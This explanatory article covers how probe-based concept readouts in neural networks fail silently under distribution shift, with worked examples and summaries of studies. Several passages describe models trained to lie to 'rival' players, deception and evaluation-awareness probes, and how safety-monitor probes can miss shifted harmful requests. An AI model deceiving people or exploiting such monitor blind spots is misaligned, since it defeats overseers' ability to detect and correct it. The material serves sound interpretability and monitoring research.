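# When interpretable concepts silently change meaning under distribution shift

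## How concepts are read from a neural network

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a piece of text, into an output through a series of arithmetic steps. Training sets the constants in those steps, and nobody assigns a meaning to the numbers in between, which make up the model's internal state. Researchers can still find human concepts in them. In some language models, true and false statements produce internal numbers that form two separate clusters, and a vision model's internal numbers can show whether a bird has a red wing. A *concept readout* is a function that turns a model's internal state into a score labeled with the name of a human concept.

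People who build a readout check it against labelled examples, where it usually matches the labels. People then apply it to other data. Any difference between the two datasets is a *distribution shift*, and after a shift the readout's score may no longer match the concept it is named after.

### Activations and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of typically thousands of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update for every token, using that token and the ones before it, and adds it to the token's vector. This running total is called the *residual stream*, and the numbers in it at a given layer and token are called *activations*.

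Reading a concept from a neural network requires choosing which of its internal vectors to read. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, ran a model on a false statement, replaced one vector at a time with its counterpart from a run on a true version of the statement, and measured how far the model's answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Replacing vectors at the end of the statement, including the one at the full stop, had a large effect, so they looked for truth there. For concepts that belong to a whole conversation, developers more often score every token and average the scores, or learn how much weight to give each token.

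A *probe* is a small classifier that someone trains on these vectors while leaving the model itself unchanged. A linear probe computes

s = w·h + b

where h is the activation vector, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. The product w·h multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, w·h measures how far h lies along it, and b fixes where zero falls. Many probes then apply the logistic function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), for example, writes the probability of a hazard as σ(w·h + b).

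There are two common ways to find w. Logistic regression starts from examples with labels y, 1 where the concept is present and 0 where it is absent, and adjusts w and b to make the average of

−y log σ(s) − (1 − y) log(1 − σ(s))

as small as possible. This quantity is near zero when the probe gives the right answer confidently, and it grows without limit for confident mistakes. Builders usually add a penalty on large weights, because with thousands of entries per vector and few examples a great many directions will separate the training data perfectly.

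The difference-of-means method takes w to be the average vector of the positive examples minus the average vector of the negative examples, so it needs no optimisation. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) uses this method with 5,000 examples of each class and vectors of 2,304 numbers, and puts the dividing line halfway between the two classes' mean scores. Suppose each vector has only two numbers, and true statements average (3, 1) while false ones average (1, 1). Then w = (2, 0), and setting b = −4 makes the score zero at the midpoint between the two averages. A new vector (2.5, 1) scores 5 − 4 = 1, which puts it on the "true" side.

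Logistic regression and difference of means can disagree even on clean data. Marks and Tegmark describe a case where truth lies along one direction and an unrelated feature varies along another that is not perpendicular to it. Logistic regression tilts its direction w to cancel the interference. This separates the training examples better, but w no longer points along truth, whereas the difference of means still does. Which method is preferable seems to depend on the concept. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compared both on one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For deception and high-stakes conversations, logistic regression was better for detection and difference of means was better for steering. Steering means adding the direction to the residual stream to change what the model writes. For sycophancy, agreement with a user's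 false belief, the pattern reversed.

### Models with a layer of named concepts

Researchers can also build concepts into a model instead of searching for them after training. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) does this with two functions, g, which maps the input x to a list of concept scores, and f, which maps those scores to the answer. The prediction is f(g(x)), so the input can affect the answer only through the concept scores.

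Their bird-identification model uses a standard collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 species. Here g scores 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and f is a single linear layer that turns the 112 scores into a species. When Koh and colleagues trained the two parts together, the model got about 3% of the attributes and 20% of the species wrong on held-out photographs. A comparable network trained on species alone got 17.5% of the species wrong, so the concept layer reduced accuracy only slightly.

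The design is attractive because a person can correct it. An *intervention* replaces a predicted concept with its correct value and lets f recompute the answer. If g misses the red wing in a photograph, a birdwatcher can set the wing colour to red, and the predicted species may change. Koh and colleagues also tested interventions on knee x-rays, where ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs, are used to predict arthritis severity on a scale from 0 to 3. Correcting two of the ten cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Some later designs also pass information about the answer alongside the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) found in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* that interventions on those designs help less when the inputs have shifted.

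Unlike probes and bottleneck models, which start from an already labelled concept, a *sparse autoencoder* starts from a model's activations. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the activation vectors from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Each direction is a *feature*. Training uses no concept labels, so the features have no names. Often a person or a language model names a feature by looking through the inputs on which it is strongest and writing a short description. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) used such named features as a bottleneck to tell landbirds from waterbirds, with 82.8% accuracy. The researchers sorted five features for each class, by name, into those that described birds and those that did not.

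### Scores, thresholds and error rates

To turn scores into decisions, someone must pick a *threshold* and flag everything above it. For example, a probe for harmful prompts might give five harmful prompts scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.35, and five harmless prompts scores of 0.70, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. The *detection rate* is the share of harmful prompts that are flagged, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless prompts that are flagged.

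| Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3 of 5 (60%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| 0.50 | 4 of 5 (80%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 0.33 | 5 of 5 (100%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |

Each row is an *operating point*. To compare probes without choosing an operating point, researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. The ten prompts form 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of a harmful and a harmless prompt. The harmful prompts at 0.95, 0.90 and 0.80 each outscore all five harmless ones, the one at 0.60 outscores four, and the one at 0.35 outscores three. The harmful prompt therefore scores higher in 22 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.88. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and below 0.5 the probe scores negative examples above positive ones more often than not.

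AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If all ten scores halved, the AUROC would stay at 0.88, but a threshold of 0.5 would catch nothing. A probe with a high AUROC can also perform poorly at a particular threshold. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to recognise conversations in which a model's answer could have serious real-world consequences. Their preferred design had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on development data. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, though, their best probe detected only 43% of the high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model on the same task.

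### Kinds of distribution shift

Statisticians sort shifts by what changes and what stays fixed. Write x for an input and y for its correct label.

In *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes, but each input keeps its correct label. For example, someone might fit a truth probe on sentences from medical textbooks and then run it on patients' own messages, where the wording is different but a true claim about aspirin is still true. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) concerns shifts like this. Koh and colleagues used the bird photographs to create a more severe shift. They cut out each bird and pasted it onto a new background. In training, each species had its own type of background (all robins against the sky, for instance), and for the test they shuffled the backgrounds. The jointly trained bottleneck model then misidentified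 the species of 48% of the birds, compared with 63% for the ordinary network. The bottleneck model got 6.9% of attributes wrong, about twice the rate for the same design on the original photographs.

In *label shift*, the proportions of the labels change, but the examples within each label look the same. Test sets often contain equal numbers of positive and negative examples, as McKenzie and colleagues' do, but real traffic does not. Suppose the probe in the worked example keeps its 80% detection rate and 20% false-alarm rate, but only one prompt in a thousand is harmful. Among 100,000 prompts, it flags 80 of the 100 harmful ones and 19,980 of the harmless ones. The share of flags that are correct falls from four in five on the balanced test set to about one in 250, while the AUROC stays the same.

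The *relation between input and label* can also change, so that the same input has a different correct label. This happens when someone redefines a concept. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes safeguards against cyber misuse that let users search source code for vulnerabilities, which the previous model's safeguards had restricted. A probe fitted to the older rule would give such requests the same scores as before and so incorrectly flag them.

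Real deployments mix all of these categories, which describe only the data. Whether a particular readout degrades depends on what it learned during fitting.

### Why the failure is silent, and who is exposed to it

The expression w·h + b returns a number for every vector, even when the concept doesn't apply, so a deception probe will score a cake recipe. The output can be close to 1 even for a vector unlike any in the fitting data. For example, the two-number probe described earlier, with w = (2, 0) and b = −4, gives the vector (5, 40) a score of 6, which the logistic function turns into 0.998. The probe ignores the second number, so it gives the same output, still labeled "true", however unusual that number is.

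People find ordinary errors by comparing predictions with the correct answers. In deployment, those answers are usually unavailable, because the readout would be unnecessary if they were easy to get.

A model's agreement with concept labels is weaker evidence than it appears. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) examines the bird dataset that Koh and colleagues used. Koh and colleagues had cleaned its attribute labels by majority vote within each species, so if most crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled as having them. A model that recognises the species from any cue can then get every attribute right without any evidence of the attribute in the picture. The voted labels match what annotators recorded for the individual photograph in only about 82% of cases. Some of the mismatch is annotator error, since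 a single crowd worker labelled each photograph. Still, Saralajew and colleagues conclude that concept accuracy far above 82% must come partly from cues to the species, which the accuracy figure alone does not show.

Companies now run probes on live traffic, mainly because probes reuse activations the monitored model has already computed and so add little computation. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that probes use about a million times less compute than language-model monitors of similar quality. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a two-stage system in which a linear probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. The whole system adds roughly 1% to compute, compared with 23.7% for its predecessor. Anthropic's system card reports a similar arrangement against cyber misuse of Claude Fable 5.1. Google has put probes into Gemini,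 as Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*.

Probes need little compute and can still be accurate. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) at Reflection AI trained a somewhat larger probe, with about 350,000 parameters and a memory of earlier tokens. They set its threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless validation conversations. In held-out conversations, it detected 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a language model reading the text.

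In a two-stage system, the stronger classifier receives only what the probe flags. It can clear the probe's false alarms, so they do fairly little harm, but it can't catch what the probe misses. If a new style of harmful request lowers the probe's scores, those requests never reach the second stage, and the only sign the operator sees is a slight drop in the number of flags.

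## Four ways a concept score and its label come apart

When a readout stops matching its label, the fault may lie in the data used to fit it, the model's internal state, the threshold, or the new inputs. These faults need different repairs, and to tell them apart we first need to state exactly what a working readout does.

### What it means to track a concept

Let c(x) be the correct label of an input x, 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it is absent, and let r(x) be the readout's score. Let P be a distribution of inputs, such as the prompts a chatbot receives in a month. The readout r, with threshold t, *tracks* c on P with error at most ε if, for inputs drawn from P,

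Pr[r(x) < t | c(x) = 1] ≤ ε and Pr[r(x) ≥ t | c(x) = 0] ≤ ε.

The left-hand condition limits misses and the right-hand one limits false alarms. Accuracy alone would be too lenient, because if one prompt in a thousand is harmful, a readout that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate but misses every harmful prompt.

We say that r *ranks* c on P if its AUROC there is close to 1. This is weaker than tracking because it doesn't depend on the threshold t. If r tracks c, then a random positive example scores above t and a random negative one scores below t, each with probability at least 1 − ε. The AUROC is therefore at least (1 − ε)², so r also ranks c. But r can rank c without tracking it if t is in the wrong place.

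Both properties depend on the readout and the input distribution, so the claim "this probe detects deception" is incomplete unless it specifies the inputs. A silent failure occurs when r tracks c on the data its builders checked but not on the data they later apply it to, and its scores look normal on both.

### A probe that reads style

Suppose someone fits a probe to separate true statements from false ones, and most of the true statements in the training data come from an encyclopaedia while most of the false ones come from a forum. The probe r ends up reading the style s, polished or rough, and nothing else. Half of all statements are true and half are polished, in training and in deployment alike. But style and truth agree in 98% of training cases and in only 40% of deployment cases. Out of 1,000 statements each:

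| Statement | Training | Deployment |
|---|---|---|
| True, polished | 490 | 200 |
| True, rough | 10 | 300 |
| False, polished | 10 | 300 |
| False, rough | 490 | 200 |

The probe scores polished statements around 0.95 and rough ones around 0.05, whether or not they are true. It correctly classifies only true polished statements and false rough ones, so its accuracy is 980/1,000 = 98% in training and 400/1,000 = 40% in deployment. The detection rate falls from 98% to 40%, the false-alarm rate rises from 2% to 60%, and the AUROC drops from 0.98 to 0.40, a mild inversion.

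The histogram still has 500 scores near 0.95 and 500 near 0.05, because its shape depends only on how many statements are polished, and that number did not change. Someone watching the flag rate or the average confidence would notice nothing.

Moving the threshold doesn't help either. Any threshold between the two clusters gives 40% accuracy, and flagging everything or nothing gives 50%. Reversing the probe gives 60%, because style and truth now disagree more often than they agree. Since r depends only on s, its error rate on any data equals the rate at which s and c disagree.

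The problem was detectable in the training data, where the probe is wrong on all 20 statements whose style doesn't match their truth. But a held-out test set of 100 statements would contain about two of these, and a 2% error rate looks like ordinary noise unless someone sorts the errors by style.

*What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026) describes a real case of this kind, a text classifier for a widely used fake-news collection that relies on many small stylistic cues. Its F1 score, which combines the share of positives found with the share of flags that are correct, fell from 0.99 on randomly held-out articles to 0.81 on topics absent from training. Positives were also rarer in the new topics, and restoring the original class balance brought F1 back to 0.94. Average precision, a ranking measure, fell from 0.9995 to 0.9475, which the study interprets as a genuine loss of discriminating power.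 This may slightly overstate the loss, since average precision also tends to fall when positives become rarer. Either way, most of the drop in F1 came from the class balance and the threshold, and only a small part from worse ranking.

### The four failures and their tests

To find the cause, an investigator needs correct labels for a sample of the new data. They can then score the frozen readout, reset only its threshold, and fit a new probe on part of the sample and score it on the rest.

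| Failure | Frozen readout's AUROC | Re-setting the threshold | Probe refitted on new labels | Further test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | Low or inverted | Little help | Works if the model also represents c | Score the frozen readout against the proxy |
| Moved representation | Low or inverted | Little help | Works | Fit one probe on old and new data together |
| Misplaced threshold | Nearly unchanged | Restores the error rates | Adds little | None needed |
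| Missing information | Near 0.5 | No help | Stays near 0.5 | Try other layers and nonlinear probes |

**The readout always tracked a proxy.** A proxy can go unnoticed because it agrees with the concept on nearly all the training data; complete agreement is called aliasing. To confirm a suspected proxy, an investigator labels the new data for the proxy s as well as the concept c and examines the cases where the two differ. The style probe, for example, would score 100% against style on both datasets. A probe refitted on the new data can pick up style again with its sign reversed and reach 60%, so only a result well above 60% would show that the model represents truth.

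That test requires guessing the proxy, but a simpler control shows whether any proxy could score well on a test set. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied directions meant to show whether a model recognizes that it is being evaluated. In the usual test set, the evaluation examples are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the others are real user requests, so surface form largely separates them. The control used directions built to carry no information about evaluation, and these still reproduced a substantial fraction of the published scores.

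**The model's representation moved.** Here r read c on the original data, but in new contexts the model encodes c along a different direction, or along the same direction with the opposite sign. For example, *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports cases where information moves from the factual side of a direction to the non-factual side during a conversation. The frozen readout fails and a refitted one succeeds, which can also happen when r read a proxy for c. Fitting a single probe on old and new data together helps distinguish the two cases. If it works on held-out examples from both, a stable representation of c probably existed and the original fit missed it. If separate probes work but the joint one fails, the representation probably moved.

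Without such a test, the cause can remain unknown. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) had language models play a game in which the model should report a secret bit, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Jayabahu fitted probes on a version where the prompt states the bit, then applied them unchanged to a version where the model must work out the bit by comparing two quantities. On rival trials, the original probes' AUROC fell to 0.282, whereas probes refitted on the new version reached 1.000. These results are compatible with two explanations. The original probes may have read a retained copy of the digit in the prompt, which would be a proxy, or the model may store inferred facts along another direction.

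**The ranking holds but the threshold no longer fits.** Only the readout's threshold, t, has to change. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) kept the prompts and a harmfulness probe fixed and updated the underlying language model. In the worst of their 18 main comparisons, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, although the AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in all 18. Resetting the threshold using stored harmless prompts brought the false-alarm rate back to its target.

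*Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) runs the same test when the inputs change. Its probe reads from a video model whether the footage so far contains enough evidence to answer a question. On an external benchmark with far fewer positives, 3,093 of the probe's 3,913 scores were still above 0.9. In the seven conditions where positives had become rarer, accuracy was on average 23 percentage points below what the best possible threshold would give. The researchers froze the probe's direction and refitted only the threshold on eight labelled videos, which closed 92.7% of that gap. This is a smaller achievement than the figure suggests, because only 13% to 29% of cases in those conditions were positive, so a threshold that flags nothing would already be right 71% to 87% of the time. The AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.76, which means the probe ranks cases only moderately well, whatever the threshold.

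**The information is absent.** If the model's state contains no trace of c on the new data, every readout of c has an AUROC of 0.5, apart from sampling noise. An AUROC well below 0.5 therefore rules this cause out, since reversing the scores turns 0.08 into 0.92. Jayabahu makes this point about truth probes that fall below chance on models trained to deceive. That result is easy to misread as proof that the model stopped representing the truth. Some published measures don't distinguish reversed scores from correct ones. For example, the score Noël examined is the AUROC's distance from 0.5, so AUROCs of 0.1 and 0.9 get the same score.

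A frozen probe's failure is never enough to show that the information is absent. *Refit the Probe* (2026) illustrates this with a state of two numbers that both equal the label y. Deleting the number the probe reads changes the state to (0, y). The frozen probe then becomes useless, but a refitted probe recovers y exactly from the other number.

Even a refitted linear probe that scores at chance shows only that no single direction carries the label at that layer. In Jayabahu's inference version, the label depends on which of two queues is longer and on whether the rule says "more" or "fewer". Neither fact alone predicts the label, nor does any weighted sum of the two. Both facts were in the prompt, but refitted probes stayed at chance through layer 16 of Gemma-2-9B and reached 1.000 only in later layers, where the label had become linearly readable.

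Refitting also needs labels from the data on which the readout fails. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 15 different instructions for the game and fitted a truth probe on ally trials under one of them. This probe was then frozen and applied to rival trials under the other 14 instructions, where its AUROCs were between 0.875 and 1.000. Probes refitted on each instruction's ally trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. Under one instruction, both the frozen and the refitted probe classified held-out ally trials perfectly, but on the same rival trials the frozen probe scored 0.986 and the refitted probe 0.080. The frozen probe's score shows that a direction ranking the bit correctly was still there, so the refitting caused this reversal. The refitted results alone could wrongly suggest that certain instructions reverse the model's representation of truth.

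### One neuron, several descriptions

The readouts so far were fitted to labelled examples. Other units, such as sparse autoencoder features, are named after the inputs that activate them most strongly, and these names can also be wrong.

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran 624,712 sentences from four collections through BERT, an early language model, and listed the ones that most strongly activated individual neurons in its final layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question site Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from one set of Wikipedia passages described dated historical events, and those from a collection of novels described characters taking something out of a coat, pocket or briefcase. Anyone who looked at only one of these three collections would have found a clear, consistent description of the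 neuron that the other two contradicted.

Neuron 221 was typical. Annotators looked at ten top sentences at a time and found a shared pattern for 80% of neurons, compared with 14% of random sets of sentences. They found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four collections. Random directions showed patterns just as often (82%), so a clear pattern among top sentences is not evidence that a direction is special to the model.

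Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this by distinguishing three kinds of concept:

- A *global* concept has a direction along which it becomes more common from any starting point in the model's space.
- A *dataset-level* concept also has a direction, but the direction works only in the region where one dataset's sentences lie.
- A *local* concept is a cluster of similar sentences with no direction at all. A neuron whose top sentences happen to fall in the cluster will seem to encode it.

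The four collections occupy largely separate regions of BERT's space, so the sentences furthest along any one direction come from a different cluster in each collection. To look for real directions, the researchers sorted each collection into fifths by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from one fifth to the next. This pattern held for 23% to 30% of neuron–word pairs within a single collection, and for 1.9% in all four. Chance alone would produce it in about 1.7% of pairs in one collection and almost never in all four. Global directions do exist, but most of the regularities in one collection do not carry over to the other three. The test uses word counts as a stand-in for concepts, so the exact proportions may not apply to a concept like truth.

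*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) adds another cause, that Bolukbasi and colleagues looked only at the highest activations. If a unit responds to pets, all its top images contain animals, so "animal" fits them as well as "pet" does. Only a weakly activating image, such as one of a bear, would show that "animal" is too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues tested this by adding wrong positive labels at random until the number of positive labels for a concept had doubled. The share of top inputs labeled with the concept did not fall for any unit.

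AUROC has the opposite weakness. When they removed half of a concept's labels, the AUROC of the unit's activation dropped noticeably for only about half of the units. Suppose 1,000 photographs include 10 dogs and 10 cats, and a unit responds equally to both. As a dog detector, it ranks each dog above the 980 other photographs and level with the 10 cats. Counting ties as half, its AUROC is 985/990, or 0.995. On a collection of only dogs and cats, it would be 0.5. The first score is near-perfect despite this proxy failure because cats were rare in the original data.

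### What a feature detects and what removing it does

A name based on the inputs that activate a unit describes what the unit detects. Many users of sparse autoencoders also want to know what happens when they remove or strengthen a feature, and they often assume that the name describes that effect too.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, using three types of autoencoder with about 65,000 features each. For every context where a feature was active, they rebuilt the model's activations with and without the feature, ran the rest of the model on each version, and calculated the difference in scores for every possible next token. If a feature always did the same thing, these differences would all point in one direction.

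Few features had effects in one stable direction. Of 239 selected features that were active across tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, three did, and another three had effects confined to a few directions. The effects of 74 were scattered, and the other 159 features matched none of the patterns tested. Some scatter is expected, because a feature that helps with copying must favour "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. The features do affect performance, since removing nine of them together cut accuracy on one task from 100% to 18.4%, compared with 93.6% after removing nine similarly active features. Features tied to facts, such as which country a city is in, were more orderly, but only 25 of the 10,632 with enough data had effects in a single direction. These results come from one layer of one model, and the exact proportions are uncertain because many features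 had no clear pattern.

A feature's effects can vary even when it tracks its concept correctly. A feature could detect mentions of France perfectly in every context and still change the output differently each time, so someone who edits it because of its name may get an unexpected result.

Detection also varies with context. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) presented 1,000 prompts in altered forms to 27 autoencoders from eight language models. In all 27, adding surrounding text or a format wrapper changed the active features more than small edits to wording or punctuation did, although the request stayed the same. They also trained linear safety classifiers on the features of two models, froze them, and looked for prompts that a classifier classified correctly in their original form but misclassified in at least two of ten altered forms. On Gemma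 3 4B, the distance between a prompt's original score and the classifier's threshold predicted these failures with an AUROC of 0.863. Adding the shifts of the features that changed most consistently improved the prediction, raising the AUROC to 0.935.

### Whether the meaning changed

It is common to say that a direction "changed meaning" in cases like these, and there are two reasonable positions on whether it did.

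One view is that the training labels determine what a direction means. The style probe was trained on truth labels, so its score is an estimate of truth that is accurate on some data and inaccurate on other data. When the data shifts, only the accuracy changes, just as a spam filter that misses a new kind of spam is still a spam filter.

A concept's labels don't fix its meaning. On Jayabahu's ally trials, the labels for "the true bit" are identical to the labels for "the answer the game prescribes", so both names fit a probe trained on them equally well. Labels with the same name can also produce quite different directions. Noël wrapped identical task texts in different pairs of wordings, with one wording in each pair announcing an evaluation and the other ordinary use, and computed a direction from each pair. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular.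 Directions from the same pair, built on separate halves of the texts, had a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different pairs had a cosine of 0.37. Directions from different pairs would often disagree about a given prompt, even though they are all labelled "evaluation".

The other position is that a direction means c only if it tracks c across contexts. This explains why "truth" was always the wrong label for the style probe. But there may be no direction that meets this standard unless researchers specify which contexts count. Once they do, "r means c" means little more than "r tracks c on these distributions", which they can test.

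Oikarinen and colleagues treat an explanation of a unit as an approximation to the whole function from inputs to activations. While the model stays frozen, that function is the same before and after a shift, so the description was already inadequate and the new data only revealed it. When Shire and Kim replaced the underlying model, the function itself changed.

"Change meaning" describes some of these failures better than others. It fits a moved representation well, because the same direction represents the concept c in one context and something else in another. It fits the other two cases less well. A proxy readout measured the same thing throughout but was mislabeled, and with a misplaced threshold, a higher score still means the concept is more likely to be present, so only the cut-off is wrong.

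The choice matters most for conclusions about the model. If only the accuracy changed, the style probe's 98% remains a result about truth, and a researcher may cite it as evidence that the model represents truth. If the probe detected style, the result is not evidence of that, even on the data where the probe worked. The choice also affects who has the burden of proof. If labels fix meaning, a builder may call a probe a truth probe as soon as it fits the labels, and critics must find the cases where it fails. If meaning requires tracking, the builder must test the probe in the relevant contexts before using the name. An operator who only needs flags with known error rates on known traffic can leave the question open, since tracking on that traffic is enough.

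## When training data cannot separate two concepts

The style probe's 20 errors on its training data could have shown, before deployment, that it tracked style rather than truth. If style and truth had agreed on all 1,000 training statements, it would have made no errors.

### The identification argument

Let c and d be two concepts, such as "the true answer" and "the answer the instructions call for". The argument has four steps:

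1. A fitting procedure takes activations and a list of labels as input. The name of the concept is not part of the input.
2. On the training data c(x) = d(x) for every x, so the labels for c and the labels for d are the same list.
3. The same procedure with the same input gives the same w and b. The "c probe" and the "d probe" are one probe with two names.
4. Only examples where c(x) ≠ d(x) could favour one name over the other, and the training data contain none.

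When the labels c and d are aliased in this way, the probe's fit gives no reason to prefer either name. Aliasing alone doesn't imply that the model represents c and d along different directions, or that the probe will fail on new data.

Testing on held-out examples from the same source doesn't help separate c from d, because they agree there too. *Diagnosing source-nested label confounding in pooled biological data* (2026) describes a classifier that passed the usual checks, including separate test samples, permutation tests and calibration. Samples with the same label tended to come from the same study and strain, so a classifier could score well by recognising where a sample came from. Its errors also looked biologically reasonable, because it mostly confused conditions from the same study, and researchers tend to study related conditions together.

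### The ally and rival experiments

In the main version of Jayabahu's ally and rival game, the prompt states the secret bit, for example that an access flag is set to 1. The model answers with one of two letters, using a code that changes on every trial, such as L for 0 and K for 1. Jayabahu recorded four labels per trial, shown here for a flag of 1 and that code:

| Label | Meaning | Ally | Rival |
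|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | The secret bit | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | The bit the game calls for | 1 | 0 |
| Letter | Whether the prescribed letter is the earlier (0) or later (1) of the two in the alphabet | 0 (K) | 1 (L) |
| Actual answer | The bit the model gave | Varies | Varies |

The changing code keeps the letter from matching the prescribed answer, but truth and the prescribed answer still coincide on every ally trial. On rival trials they are always opposites, so if a probe is fitted on ally trials and tested on rival trials, its AUROC for truth and its AUROC for the prescribed answer sum to 1. Each AUROC is computed from pairs of rival trials, one with a true bit of 1 and one with a true bit of 0. If the probe scores the trial with true bit 1 higher, the pair counts as correct for truth and incorrect for the prescribed answer. If it scores the other trial higher, the reverse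 holds, and a tie counts as half for each.

In the main experiment, Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with reinforcement learning until it answered falsely on every rival trial. Truth probes fitted on ally trials at the final layer then had an average AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials over three training runs. The same probes had an AUROC of 0.994 when scored against the prescribed answer instead of the truth. Jayabahu also fitted truth probes on ally and rival trials combined, so that the truth and prescribed-answer labels differed. These probes had an AUROC of 1.000 in all three runs, so truth could still be decoded from the model's activations.

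Aliasing doesn't always produce an inversion. One version of Llama-3.1-8B gave rivals the same bit on every trial, regardless of the truth, and its ally-fitted probe scored 0.815 on rival trials. A second version, trained with a different step size and batch size, learned the whole game, and its probe scored 0.056. The labels were aliased in both cases, and a researcher could not have predicted from the ally trials which result would occur.

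The mixed probes had 700 training examples and the ally probes about 350, and Jayabahu didn't run a comparison with equal numbers. More ally trials would carry the same ambiguity, so sample size seems unlikely to explain a jump from 0.006 to 1.000, but the experiment doesn't rule out that it contributed. The prompt also states the bit, so the mixed probe may read a retained copy of it, which is a more serious limit. Probes also recovered a bit that the model had to infer, as described earlier, but no model in that version of the game deceived rivals reliably. Fitting a mixed probe also requires labelled examples of deception, which an operator may not have if nobody has yet caught the model deceiving.

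A perfect AUROC shows that a linear function can recover the bit, but not that the model uses it. To test for use, Jayabahu added the probes' directions to the residual stream on rival trials where the bit was 1. In the reward-trained Gemma model, the mixed direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. In a model that had only been instructed to deceive, changing the strength of the mixed direction moved the share of truthful answers between 37% and 52%, while the ally direction moved it between 16% and 93%. The mixed direction therefore had less influence on the answers even though it predicted the truth better. Stronger steering raised the truthful share to 57% in a reward-trained Qwen2.5-14B, but the steering was the same on every trial, so it may simply have biased the model towards answering 1.

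### Frozen and refitted probes

Aliasing also affects comparisons between conditions. When Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B different instructions, the refitted probes' scores on rival trials varied far more than the frozen probe's. The training data are still ambiguous at each refit, so a change of wording may be enough to switch which concept the probe tracks.

Differences in how often the model lied don't explain the spread. Under two of the instructions it lied to rivals equally often, on about 80% of trials, but the refitted probes had AUROCs of 0.998 and 0.080. Jayabahu found 12 pairs of instructions with similar deception rates. Within these pairs, the refitted AUROCs differed by a median of 0.335. The frozen probe's scores, available for ten of the pairs, differed by a median of 0.025.

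A frozen probe can also be the worse choice, as it was when the game changed from a stated bit to an inferred one. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) made a similar comparison on a model as it went through reinforcement learning on coding tasks. The score of a probe frozen on the original model fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while that of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell to 0.792. Refitting avoided about half of the loss. The rest could be because the model lost the information or because the information is no longer linearly readable, and the comparison can't distinguish the two.

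*Represented but misread* (2026) found much smaller losses for probes that detect a text's authorship. It measured them in d′, the gap between two classes' average scores in standard deviations. Moving a probe between the original and the fully trained model lowered d′ by at most 0.15 on average at any depth when the probe was applied to the text's own tokens. At the later position where the model prepares its answer, probes transferred only partially. How well a frozen probe works after training seems to depend a lot on the token position it is applied to, so Jayabahu's advice to report frozen and refitted scores side by side is sensible.

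### Labels that almost always agree

Complete aliasing is easy to build into a game and probably rare elsewhere. Near-agreement is more common, and it makes the informative examples scarce. For instance, researchers often train deception probes on pairs of instructions, one asking for honesty and one for deception, and use the instruction as the label. Jayabahu works out how often this label matches "the model lied", on trials where the deceptive instruction calls for a lie:

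γ = ½[(1 − d_honest) + d_deceptive]

Here d_honest and d_deceptive are the model's lying rates under the two instructions. Llama-3.1-8B lied on 11.8% of trials under the honest instruction and 68.8% under the deceptive one, so γ = ½(0.882 + 0.688) = 0.785. Gemma-2-9B followed both instructions every time, so γ = 1 and the two labels were aliased. A researcher who wants 25 trials on which the labels disagree needs about 25/(1 − γ) trials in total, which is 100 when γ is 0.75 and 2,500 when γ is 0.99, but no number of trials is enough when γ is 1.

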